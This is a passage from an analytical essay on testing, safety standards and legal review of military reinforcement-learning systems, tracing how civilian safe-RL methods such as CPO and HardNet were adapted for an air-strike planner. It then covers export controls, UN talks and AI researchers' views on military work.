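| 0.1% | 2,995 | Safety integrity level 3 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | Safety integrity level 4, the strictest |
| One in a million | About 3 million | "Improbable" in the US military's safety standard |

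A single violation raises the requirement. Showing that a rate is below 5% takes 93 trials if one of them has a violation.

Even the last row is feasible in simulation. If each mission takes a minute to simulate, 1,000 computers can run 3 million missions in about two days. Live testing is far slower. The AI agents on the X-62A test aircraft carried out 27 intercepts in April 2026, and at 27 a month, 3 million would take more than 9,000 years. Even if none of the 27 broke a limit, they can only rule out a violation rate above about 10.5%. Claims about very rare failures therefore depend on the simulator, or on an argument about the design that doesn't rely on counting trials.

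The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 300 missions, with 30 near-copies of each of ten scenarios, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, they have little more than ten independent trials. A record without violations then rules out only violation rates above about 26%.

Repeated retraining and testing makes it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass by chance. A policy with a true violation rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing a 59-trial test. If a developer trains and tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. An official who sees only the successful test would be too confident in that policy. The developer can address this by reporting every attempt or by testing the chosen policy again on new missions.

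The calculation assumes that p stays the same, but an enemy can change it. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object whenever it meets one unusual arrangement of decoys, which appears in 0.5% of simulated missions. The drone has a 22% chance of completing 299 simulated missions without a violation. If it does, the testers would correctly conclude that its violation rate in simulation is below 1%. But if an enemy discovers the weakness and arranges decoys that way in half of all real missions, the rate rises to 50%, even though the drone is the same.

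More trials would have exposed this weakness, but not a weakness to decoys that the simulator never generates. Testers can also ask people to play the enemy and search for ways to make the system fail. This finds weaknesses better than sampling missions at random, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often a real enemy would find the same weaknesses.

### Mishaps and wrong targets

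Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, weapons programs must eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the risk from the rest. They rank possible mishaps by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from frequent to improbable. A mishap that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. "Improbable" generally means a chance below one in a million, but even an improbable catastrophic mishap is a medium risk that an official has to approve. Higher risks need approval from more senior officials.

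The standard treats software differently because software failures are hard to predict from past failure rates. The more control a program has over dangerous hardware, the more scrutiny it gets. A learned policy would therefore need more analysis and testing if it fired a weapon itself than if it only advised an operator.

The standard also ranks remedies, from most to least preferred: removing the hazard from the design, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and relying on procedures and training. A physical device that keeps a warhead from arming therefore ranks above a warning light for the operator.

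Broadly, this standard defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. That covers accidents, but not the death and destruction a weapon is meant to cause.

| Event | System safety | Targeting law |
|---|---|---|
| A missile explodes while a crew loads it | A mishap | Not an attack |
| A program mistakes a bus for a military truck and attacks it | Probably a mishap, since nobody meant to hit a bus | Did the attackers do everything feasible to check the target? |
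| A missile hits a school that an analyst had listed as a barracks | Possibly no mishap, since the missile hit the building it was aimed at | Did the attackers do everything feasible to check the target? |
| A missile hits a military target and kills as many neighbors as the planners expected | No mishap | Were the expected deaths excessive? |

The school is the difficult case. A broad reading of the standard would include the deaths because they are unintentional in the ordinary sense, but an engineer who examines the missile finds no fault to repair. Officials likewise blamed the targeting process, not the missile, after the strike on the school in Minab.

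A safety review could therefore approve a learned targeting system that performs perfectly against whatever list it receives. A separate review under targeting law needs to determine whether the list is right and whether the expected harm is acceptable.

### Legal review under Article 36

Additional Protocol I also requires a country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances (Article 36). The rule is still in force in its original 1977 wording. China is a party to the Protocol. The United States isn't, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

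The reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. They ask, for example, whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a specific military target. To answer the last question for a learned policy, they need test results showing how often it would attack a bus instead of a military truck in the places where the force expects to use it. A violation rate that counts lost aircraft doesn't measure this.

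Article 36 is a limited safeguard because each government reviews its own weapons by its own method and doesn't have to publish the result. The article also has no rule on whether retraining a policy makes it a new weapon. A favorable review approves only the weapon, so the commander still has to judge proportionality and take precautions for each attack.

### Directive 3000.09

In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

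The directive doesn't ban such weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, contrary to many news reports. It requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the *Defense Primer* explains that this doesn't mean a person in the loop for each attack. A commander could exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where and when to use the weapon.

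Some of its requirements address the weaknesses of a simulated violation rate. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. If machine learning later changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again. A policy that kept learning in the field would need new tests after every such change, so a force would probably have to freeze it before use.

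The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also goes further than the mishap standard. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version's aim of reducing failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The causes of such failures include human error, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks. An attack on a bus that a program misclassified as a truck is clearly an unintended engagement. The strike on the wrongly listed school is harder to classify, because somebody intended to hit that building. The directive separately requires everyone who authorizes or operates these weapons to follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

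Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. One exception is for certain supervised systems that defend a crewed base or vehicle against very fast or very large attacks. A version of Palmas's defense against drone swarms might qualify if an operator supervised it. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. In 2023, DefenseScoop spent months asking the Pentagon how it was conducting them and learned little.

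The directive is also about weapons, and a program that only recommends a strike plan, such as Bagci and colleagues', may not count as a weapon. A House draft of the annual defense bill would fill part of this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the draft would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force.

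The directive may change soon, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if it shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the new version by early December. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons for it.

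Congress has mostly relied on such reporting duties. The Pentagon must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, describes an enacted amendment that adds legal reviews to this reporting. But Congress has not legislated on the reliability of the Pentagon's AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

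A Senate draft would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the draft's final passage as uncertain.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is hurrying to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the armed services' drone programs. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should start operating by October 1, 2027.

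### A dispute over the meaning of safety

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, argue that AI developers still use the terms of safety engineering but have weakened their meaning. A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a target set beforehand, but they write that in Google DeepMind's safety framework it helps to set the target. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds, whereas AI developers use the word for probing a model for harmful outputs, often with no particular application in mind.

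Their deeper objection is to who decides how much risk is acceptable. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure the risk, and the public's representatives should set the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both and justify looser limits by pointing to a race with China. They warn that an official who reads the words "safety case" may assume that a system meets military standards and approve it.

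Their main target is foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and their criticism fits military RL less well. A budget of 5% for three named violations is much more specific than a promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", one of the phrases they criticize. But their criticism about who decides still applies. Bagci and colleagues chose the 5% themselves. That is reasonable in an experiment, but it doesn't give an official a reason to accept the same figure.

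Returning to the traditional meaning of safety also wouldn't guarantee that a system protects civilians. Khlaaf and Myers West say the traditional term covers human lives, the environment "or even military assets". A policy that brings every drone home could be safe in that sense even if the drones harm civilians.

Developers could reply that the old methods don't fit learned systems well. A fault tree works best when engineers know how each part can fail, but a neural network can act badly in an unforeseen situation even when no part is broken. Harm can also come from the goal itself. A drone that flies over a town to avoid radar may be doing exactly what it was rewarded for in training. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that a system's intent can be a source of harm, but they think research on AI alignment has confused intent with safety. In RL, intent and safety are hard to separate because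 the reward determines much of what the policy does to the people around it.

### The cost of waiting

Another reply is that people can die during the wait for better evidence. Suppose 100 attack drones approach a city each month, and each one that gets through kills one person on average. The present defense stops 80 of them, and a learned one would stop 90. Requiring the learned defense to be nearly perfect before it is used would then lead to ten more deaths for every month of delay.

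The Pentagon has made a related argument about speed. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for its counter-drone task force, who said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat. In November, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo that aims to reform the long approval process for weapons that destroy drones.

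But the argument works only if the new system's own mistakes are rare enough. Suppose the learned defense sometimes shoots down an airliner with 200 people on board. If this happens in one engagement out of 10,000, it adds an expected two deaths a month, and the system still saves a net eight lives. At one in 2,000, it adds ten deaths and the benefit disappears. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 6,000 trials without such a mistake. After 299 such trials, the rate could still be almost 1%, which would mean nearly 200 expected deaths a month.

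Running 6,000 simulated engagements needn't take long. Most of the delay would come from building a simulator with realistic civilian air traffic and checking it against real radar data. If the developers skip that work, nobody can know whether introducing the system early saves lives or leads to more deaths.

Khlaaf and Myers West would object to part of this calculation because they reject human performance as a standard for AI, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to look for new kinds of mistakes and include them in the comparison, but a weaker reason not to compare at all, since people under attack already face the risks that the present defense doesn't prevent.

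The AI Now Institute goes further and sees a strong case for a moratorium on military uses of AI until developers can provide sufficient assurance. A moratorium would prevent harm from bad systems, but it would also delay a defense that already had good evidence behind it. A narrower approval might reduce both the harm and the delay. An army could first use the learned defense where there is no civilian air traffic, and extend its use as evidence accumulates. There is also less reason to hurry the approval of a weapon that attacks than of one that intercepts drones over a city, unless the attacking weapon would replace one that does more harm to civilians.

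### Chinese experts on testing

People who argue from a race assume that a rival will move faster if one side stops to test. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) offers some evidence about the rival's view. Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Members of the Chinese military or its academies wrote 20 of the articles, and defense industry researchers wrote 16.

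The experts were enthusiastic about military AI but worried that China's military standards, testing and evaluation were not robust enough. Many had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI systems, which they feared might kill civilians, hit friendly forces, or help start or escalate a war. They also thought such systems might fight less well, so an army that skips testing may not gain the advantage it hopes for.

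They were also concerned about how military data is collected and managed, which affects simulation because developers need data from real operations to check whether a simulator is accurate. Many of the experts also believed that China lagged behind the United States, while American officials worry about falling behind China. Fear of falling behind could push both countries to shorten their tests.

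The articles are at least four years old, and Bresnick cautions that it is unclear how well the authors' perceptions match reality. Some authors may not have known about secret programs, and censorship may have removed franker criticism. The articles are good evidence that Chinese specialists took the problem seriously, but they can't show how China tests its weapons in 2026.

### The UN talks

An international agreement could reduce the pressure to compete by holding several countries to the same rules. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular types of arms. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

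The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

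Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss chair of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

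So far, the talks have produced no binding rule for an official approving a weapon. A future agreement could require human control without specifying how to test for it. If it did cover testing, negotiators would have to decide which harms to count and how rare they must be, and governments would need a way to check one another's results without revealing how their weapons work.

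## How dual-use framing affects the transfer of methods

Legal reviews and testing rules apply to weapons, but many of the methods in a weapon that uses machine learning come from research with no military purpose. A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. Almost any general learning algorithm fits that definition, so the label alone explains little about how a method moves from civilian to military use. That move is easier to trace in the strike-planning study by Bagci and colleagues, who list the source of every learning method they used and what they had to change.

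### From running robots to air strikes

The oldest of their safe RL methods is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues first tested in 2017 on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In another, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs.

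Bagci and colleagues took the PPO-Lagrangian method from Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an OpenAI paper in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduced FOCOPS. Its first tests used walking robots limited to half the speed that an unconstrained robot reached, and repeated Achiam and colleagues' circle task. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024), the most recent source, introduced a neural network layer that keeps a network's output within given limits. Its first uses included solving optimization problems and controlling safety-critical systems.

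| Method | First tests | Main changes for strike planning |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Robots running in circles or gathering apples | No adjustment for the length of an episode, because a mission is a single decision |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Robots moving among hazards | The budget applies to one decision instead of the total cost of a long episode |
| FOCOPS | Walking robots with a speed limit, and circle tasks | The cost is in different units, and the policy picks from a list instead of setting continuous movements |
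| HardNet | Constrained prediction, optimization and control | The layer acts on the probabilities of whole plans, and a new risk model decides which plans to allow |

The first three methods needed only small changes, and Bagci and colleagues kept their update rules and default settings. HardNet needed much more work because the published layer enforces limits already written as equations, and no equation gives the chance that a plan will lose an aircraft. Bagci and colleagues therefore built the risk model, a rule that limits dangerous experiments, and a step that checks the model against simulated missions. When the plans are given as a list, the layer does no more than a mask would. Most of what makes HardNet-PPO suitable for planning strikes is therefore new.

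A method can also fail to transfer. ASCPO, designed for tasks with many steps, learned almost nothing about strike planning when run with its published settings.

The biggest change was to the definition of the cost, from the number of steps outside a zone to the number of missions that break one of the three limits. This required no change to the algorithms. The transfer also didn't remove any protection for bystanders, because the robot tests of CPO and FOCOPS had no bystanders.

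### Papers, code, benchmarks, people and money

Much of the transfer of methods happened through papers. Of the 34 references in Bagci and colleagues' study, 11 are about military planning, air combat or wargaming. The other 23 cover general learning methods, benchmarks and statistics, including a 1934 paper that supplies the 95% bound on violation rates.

Public code also helped methods transfer, because papers rarely specify every detail of an algorithm. Bagci and colleagues checked each published method against its authors' code. Zhang, Vuong and Ross had earlier thanked Achiam for making the CPO code public, so public code helped both a robotics comparison and a strike planner.

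Benchmark results influenced which methods the researchers tried, although no robot benchmark became part of the planner. The researchers included CPO and FOCOPS because an independent comparison on operations research problems had found that family of methods to be the most stable.

Shared authors and funding seem to have played little part in the transfer. The study's four authors, three at Istanbul Technical University and one at Stanford, wrote none of the four source papers. A center backed by the US National Science Foundation supported Achiam's work on CPO, and Berkeley Deep Drive and Siemens also funded the project. Bagci and colleagues name no funder in their acknowledgments.

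Using CPO in a strike planner did not require government influence over researchers, but other transfers depend on people and money. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe proposals from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to place military AI research centers inside universities, and a Chinese strategy that integrates universities with defense institutions. In such cases, a government can influence what researchers study and publish, and whom they hire.

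*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) discusses what is needed to convert a civilian capability into a military one, including further research, combining software with military hardware, testing, and making the result work with existing systems. Hickey, of OpenAI, writes mainly about the large models behind chatbots, but the same list is useful here. Bagci and colleagues did the research, which needed modest resources. A simulated mission takes three or four seconds, so one training run of 8,000 missions needs roughly seven to nine hours of simulation. They have not yet had to obtain reliable intelligence about real defenses, connect their software to a military planning system, or compare the simulator with real missions.

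### Military use in civilian impact statements

Some civilian researchers acknowledge that armed forces may use their work. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

*Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that starts a program on tasks it can nearly do and gradually shifts to the one it has to master. For example, a simulated object first learns to pass through wide gates and later through a narrow one. In their impact statement, the researchers list uses of RL ranging from elderly care to autonomous vehicles and the military. They call the immediate consequences of their work "hard to estimate" because its benefits apply equally to all of these uses.

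*Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that trains on a few related tasks and then generates policies for new ones. A simulated robot arm trained on the top four blocks of a tower could also move the four below them. The paper mentions military applications in one sentence, as a potential negative impact that is a common concern in robotics, and doesn't discuss how likely or serious that impact is.

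Klink and colleagues are right that the inventors of a general method can't predict who will use it, but inventors can describe what it makes easier. Other researchers have since used training that gets gradually harder to teach a civilian drone to fly through dense forest and to help another drone withstand false position signals. Both abilities would be useful to an attack drone. Subramanian and colleagues' method might help a weapon handle situations that were not in its training. It would also make approval harder, because officials would need to know which of the generated policies anyone had tested.

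Zhang, Vuong and Ross also wrote an impact statement, which discusses the difficulty of choosing penalties and the advantages of constraints. It doesn't mention military use, although their method was later used in a strike planner. Bagci and colleagues cite neither Klink and colleagues nor Subramanian and colleagues. Three statements are too few to establish a pattern, but the omission of military use from an impact statement isn't evidence that a method is unsuitable for it.

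The civilian papers also invite other uses in ordinary terms. Zhang, Vuong and Ross value simplicity because it makes RL easier for researchers in other fields to apply. Min and Azizan call further applications of HardNet "a promising direction". Neither invitation mentions or excludes armed forces.

### Decision support, protection and defense

Bagci and colleagues use the term "decision support" in their title, though they state in the first sentence of the abstract that the decisions concern air strikes. The term is accurate in that a planning staff is supposed to choose whether to use the system's plan. But it doesn't indicate how carefully the staff would check the plan, and no planners took part in the experiment.

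That omission matters because people often defer to a program's flawed advice, especially under time pressure, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn. They would ban AI systems that give orders to soldiers. The ban would not cover a planner that only makes recommendations, but if the staff approved every plan, the program would in effect be directing the aircrews. Someone would have to measure how often the staff reject bad plans to know whether the program is advising or directing.

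Bagci and colleagues also state that they used no classified or export-controlled data. This is useful to know, but it doesn't limit what someone could do with the methods.

The title of Norkin's paper on weapon allocation includes "critical infrastructure protection", which names what the defender wants to save. But the same mathematics can help an attacker destroy infrastructure if the targets in the formula are power stations instead of incoming missiles. The word "defense" in Palmas's title likewise indicates who is under attack, but not whose lives the program protects.

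### Does the description change anything?

There is little evidence that a harmless description helps military research pass review, attract money or find users, though critics may suspect it does. Zhang and colleagues report that NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 after ethics advisers reviewed them, so reviewers sometimes do act on possible harms. But they don't report whether any of the four had a military use, or whether the papers' wording affected the decisions.

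In their survey of AI researchers, opposition to military work depended heavily on its purpose: 58% strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. The survey asked about different applications, so it doesn't show whether describing the same application differently would change opinions. It might, since a strike planner deals with routes and fuel as well as attacks, and some people might object less if its designers presented it as a logistics tool. Researchers could test this by sending reviewers or funders the same proposal with two different descriptions and comparing their decisions.

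There is better evidence that a known military customer can change a company's behavior. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it as deployed.

Calling research dual use can also harm civilian science. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments unsure of AI's military value will restrict publication and researchers' travel as a precaution. A university that emphasizes the military uses of its work to win funding might later find it harder to publish that work or employ foreign students.

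### Whether better limits make weapons safer

The best argument for transfer is that a weapon with explicit limits is preferable to one without them. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tests with the ant robot, a fixed penalty weight of 1 led to very large constraint violations, while a weight of 5 stopped the robot from earning any reward. Their method, CPO, automatically found a workable balance between reward and constraint. Designers of military systems face the same difficulty in choosing a penalty weight, and a bad guess could kill people.

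Bagci and colleagues' results support this argument for the limits they chose. HardNet-PPO had far fewer violations than the unconstrained method, and fewer than two fixed rules that involve no learning. Under one rule, labeled "doctrinal", 31% of 1,000 missions broke a limit, and under a more aggressive one, 80% did. The comparison with the rules is weaker, because the researchers wrote the rules for earlier scenarios and didn't adapt them, and the labels don't represent any force's doctrine.

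Staying out of closed airspace could also help a force comply with the law if the airspace belongs to a neutral country. But the model includes no civilians, so the experiment provides no evidence that a constrained planner would follow the rules of distinction and proportionality more closely.

A rival argument is that success at protecting one's own side makes force easier to choose. According to Hickey, Sterbenz and Trager argue that autonomous weapons have this effect because fewer soldiers have to be deployed. Fewer people may die at first, but escalation may become more likely.

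Suppose a government values the destruction of a target at 10 and an aircrew at 100. If the chance of losing the crew is 11%, the expected loss is 11, and the government doesn't attack. If better planning cuts the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.5, and it attacks. If the attack is expected to harm two civilians, the better planning has raised expected civilian casualties from zero to two, even though it hasn't made the attack itself more destructive. The two percentages are close to the simulated results for the unconstrained method and HardNet-PPO.

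In the simulation, HardNet-PPO also had an effect in the other direction, because it deferred in about 26% of missions. A force that switched to it from the unconstrained method would have to plan about 36% more missions before it carried out more attacks in total. A wargame of single strikes can't show whether lower losses would lead a government to order that many more missions. Sterbenz and Trager's argument is plausible, but evidence for it would have to come from the decisions of real governments.

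The two arguments are compatible, since each strike could become more predictable while the number of strikes rises. A limit on civilian harm would help with both because it would apply to every additional strike.

### Who benefits from publication

Publication gives everyone the same papers and code, but some groups are better able to use them. A small university team can build a research planner with a commercial game. To plan real strikes, a force also needs aircraft, trained crews and up-to-date intelligence, so the most capable forces probably gain the most. Publication also helps their opponents, since a defender who knew that Bagci and colleagues' policies mostly repeat one plan per scenario could prepare for that plan.

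It would be hard to keep such methods from armed forces by controlling the technology. Hickey rates how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military use at each stage of development, and gives algorithms a "very low" rating. Hickey sees computing power as a more promising target for controls, but programs this small use too little of it. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) criticize a US executive order, since revoked, that required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a rough count, training the neural networks in Bagci and colleagues' planner takes less than 10¹⁵ operations, under a hundred-billionth of that threshold.

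Khlaaf and colleagues think the debate about dual use has concentrated too much on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and has neglected surveillance and targeting, where armed forces already use AI. They would pay more attention to data, because they think what a system learns is more distinctive than how it learns. The strike planner partly supports this view, since its algorithms are general and its scenarios and cost function make it military. But restrictions on data would hardly have affected the study, which relied on a public database. Such restrictions would matter more to a force that needed accurate information about an enemy's defenses.

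Bagci and colleagues published the formulas for their reward and cost, so anyone can check whom those formulas protect. Secrecy prevents outsiders from making the same check for the military systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list. Publication lets other people find faults, though it doesn't oblige an armed force to fix them.

Military researchers could compromise by publishing the objective, the limits, the test design and the results, while withholding trained policies and operational details. Readers could then see whom the system is supposed to protect and how often it failed in tests. But they could not rerun the tests, so they would have to trust the reported numbers.

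### What AI researchers think

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues sent a survey to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the US military at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public.

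The 17% response rate may have biased the results, and people don't always do what they say they would. Opinions can also change quickly. The share who wanted AI safety to have a higher priority rose from 47% in a 2016 survey to 68% in 2019, although the two surveys defined safety differently. In 2025, Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that many institutions had quietly moved away from public commitments to keep civilian AI research independent of the military.

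CPO's inventors didn't have to work on the strike planner for it to use their method, so refusing to work on weapons wouldn't have prevented the transfer. Researchers' views on publication are more relevant. In the survey, 59% agreed that institutions should review the ethical implications of research before publishing it. But 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, while only 22% thought the same of trained models. Bagci and colleagues used descriptions and code and trained their own models, so withholding trained models, the form of secrecy respondents found most acceptable, would not have slowed them down.

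### Proposals for universities and governments

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want institutions to disclose military funding and to keep civilian and military staff, models and money apart. They say students and junior researchers should join classified work only if they actively choose to. Review boards like those for biosafety could assess the military implications of AI projects.

These measures would probably have had little effect on the methods behind the strike planner. CPO's acknowledgments list no military funder to disclose, and a review board in 2017 would have examined research on a robot running in circles. The measures better suit projects with military or intelligence sponsors, such as Panda and Guo's work on drones, which a UK intelligence fellowship program supported. Even then, a board would have to look at the research itself. For example, the Pentagon's Minerva Research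 Initiative helped pay for Zhang and colleagues' survey, which recorded researchers' objections to military work.

They also propose that countries agree on standards for validating military AI, with tests in unfamiliar conditions and checks after deployment. The standards would apply to a strike planner wherever its algorithms came from. If they included harm to civilians, they would also address the most important omission in Bagci and colleagues' tests.

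Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want clearer law on civilian AI research that armed forces reuse. They worry that laboratories, and even researchers, could become lawful targets. The risk seems greater for a data center that runs military software than for a researcher who wrote a general algorithm, because Additional Protocol I protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

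### Export rules and published research

The US Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods and technology, exclude the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, its results must be of a kind that researchers normally share widely, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

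The exclusion therefore depends on whether researchers are free to publish, not on how useful the research would be in a weapon. A project with military funding can qualify if the sponsor lets the researchers publish freely, while a civilian project with a secrecy agreement may not. Calling either project dual use doesn't change whether it qualifies. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations separately control weapons and technical information about them. Under these regulations, helping a foreign force design a weapon can require a license even if the underlying science is public.

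China's government proposed a similar boundary on October 16, 2026, in draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. According to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

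The 2020 paper that introduced FOCOPS thanks the computing staff of NYU Shanghai for technical support. Because the method is published, it would be exempt even if one of the 23 categories described it, and so would the other published methods in the strike planner.

Both countries' rules therefore give governments the most control over a method before publication, when its uses are hardest to foresee. To restrict CPO, officials would have had to recognize its military value while its inventors were testing it on robots that gathered apples.
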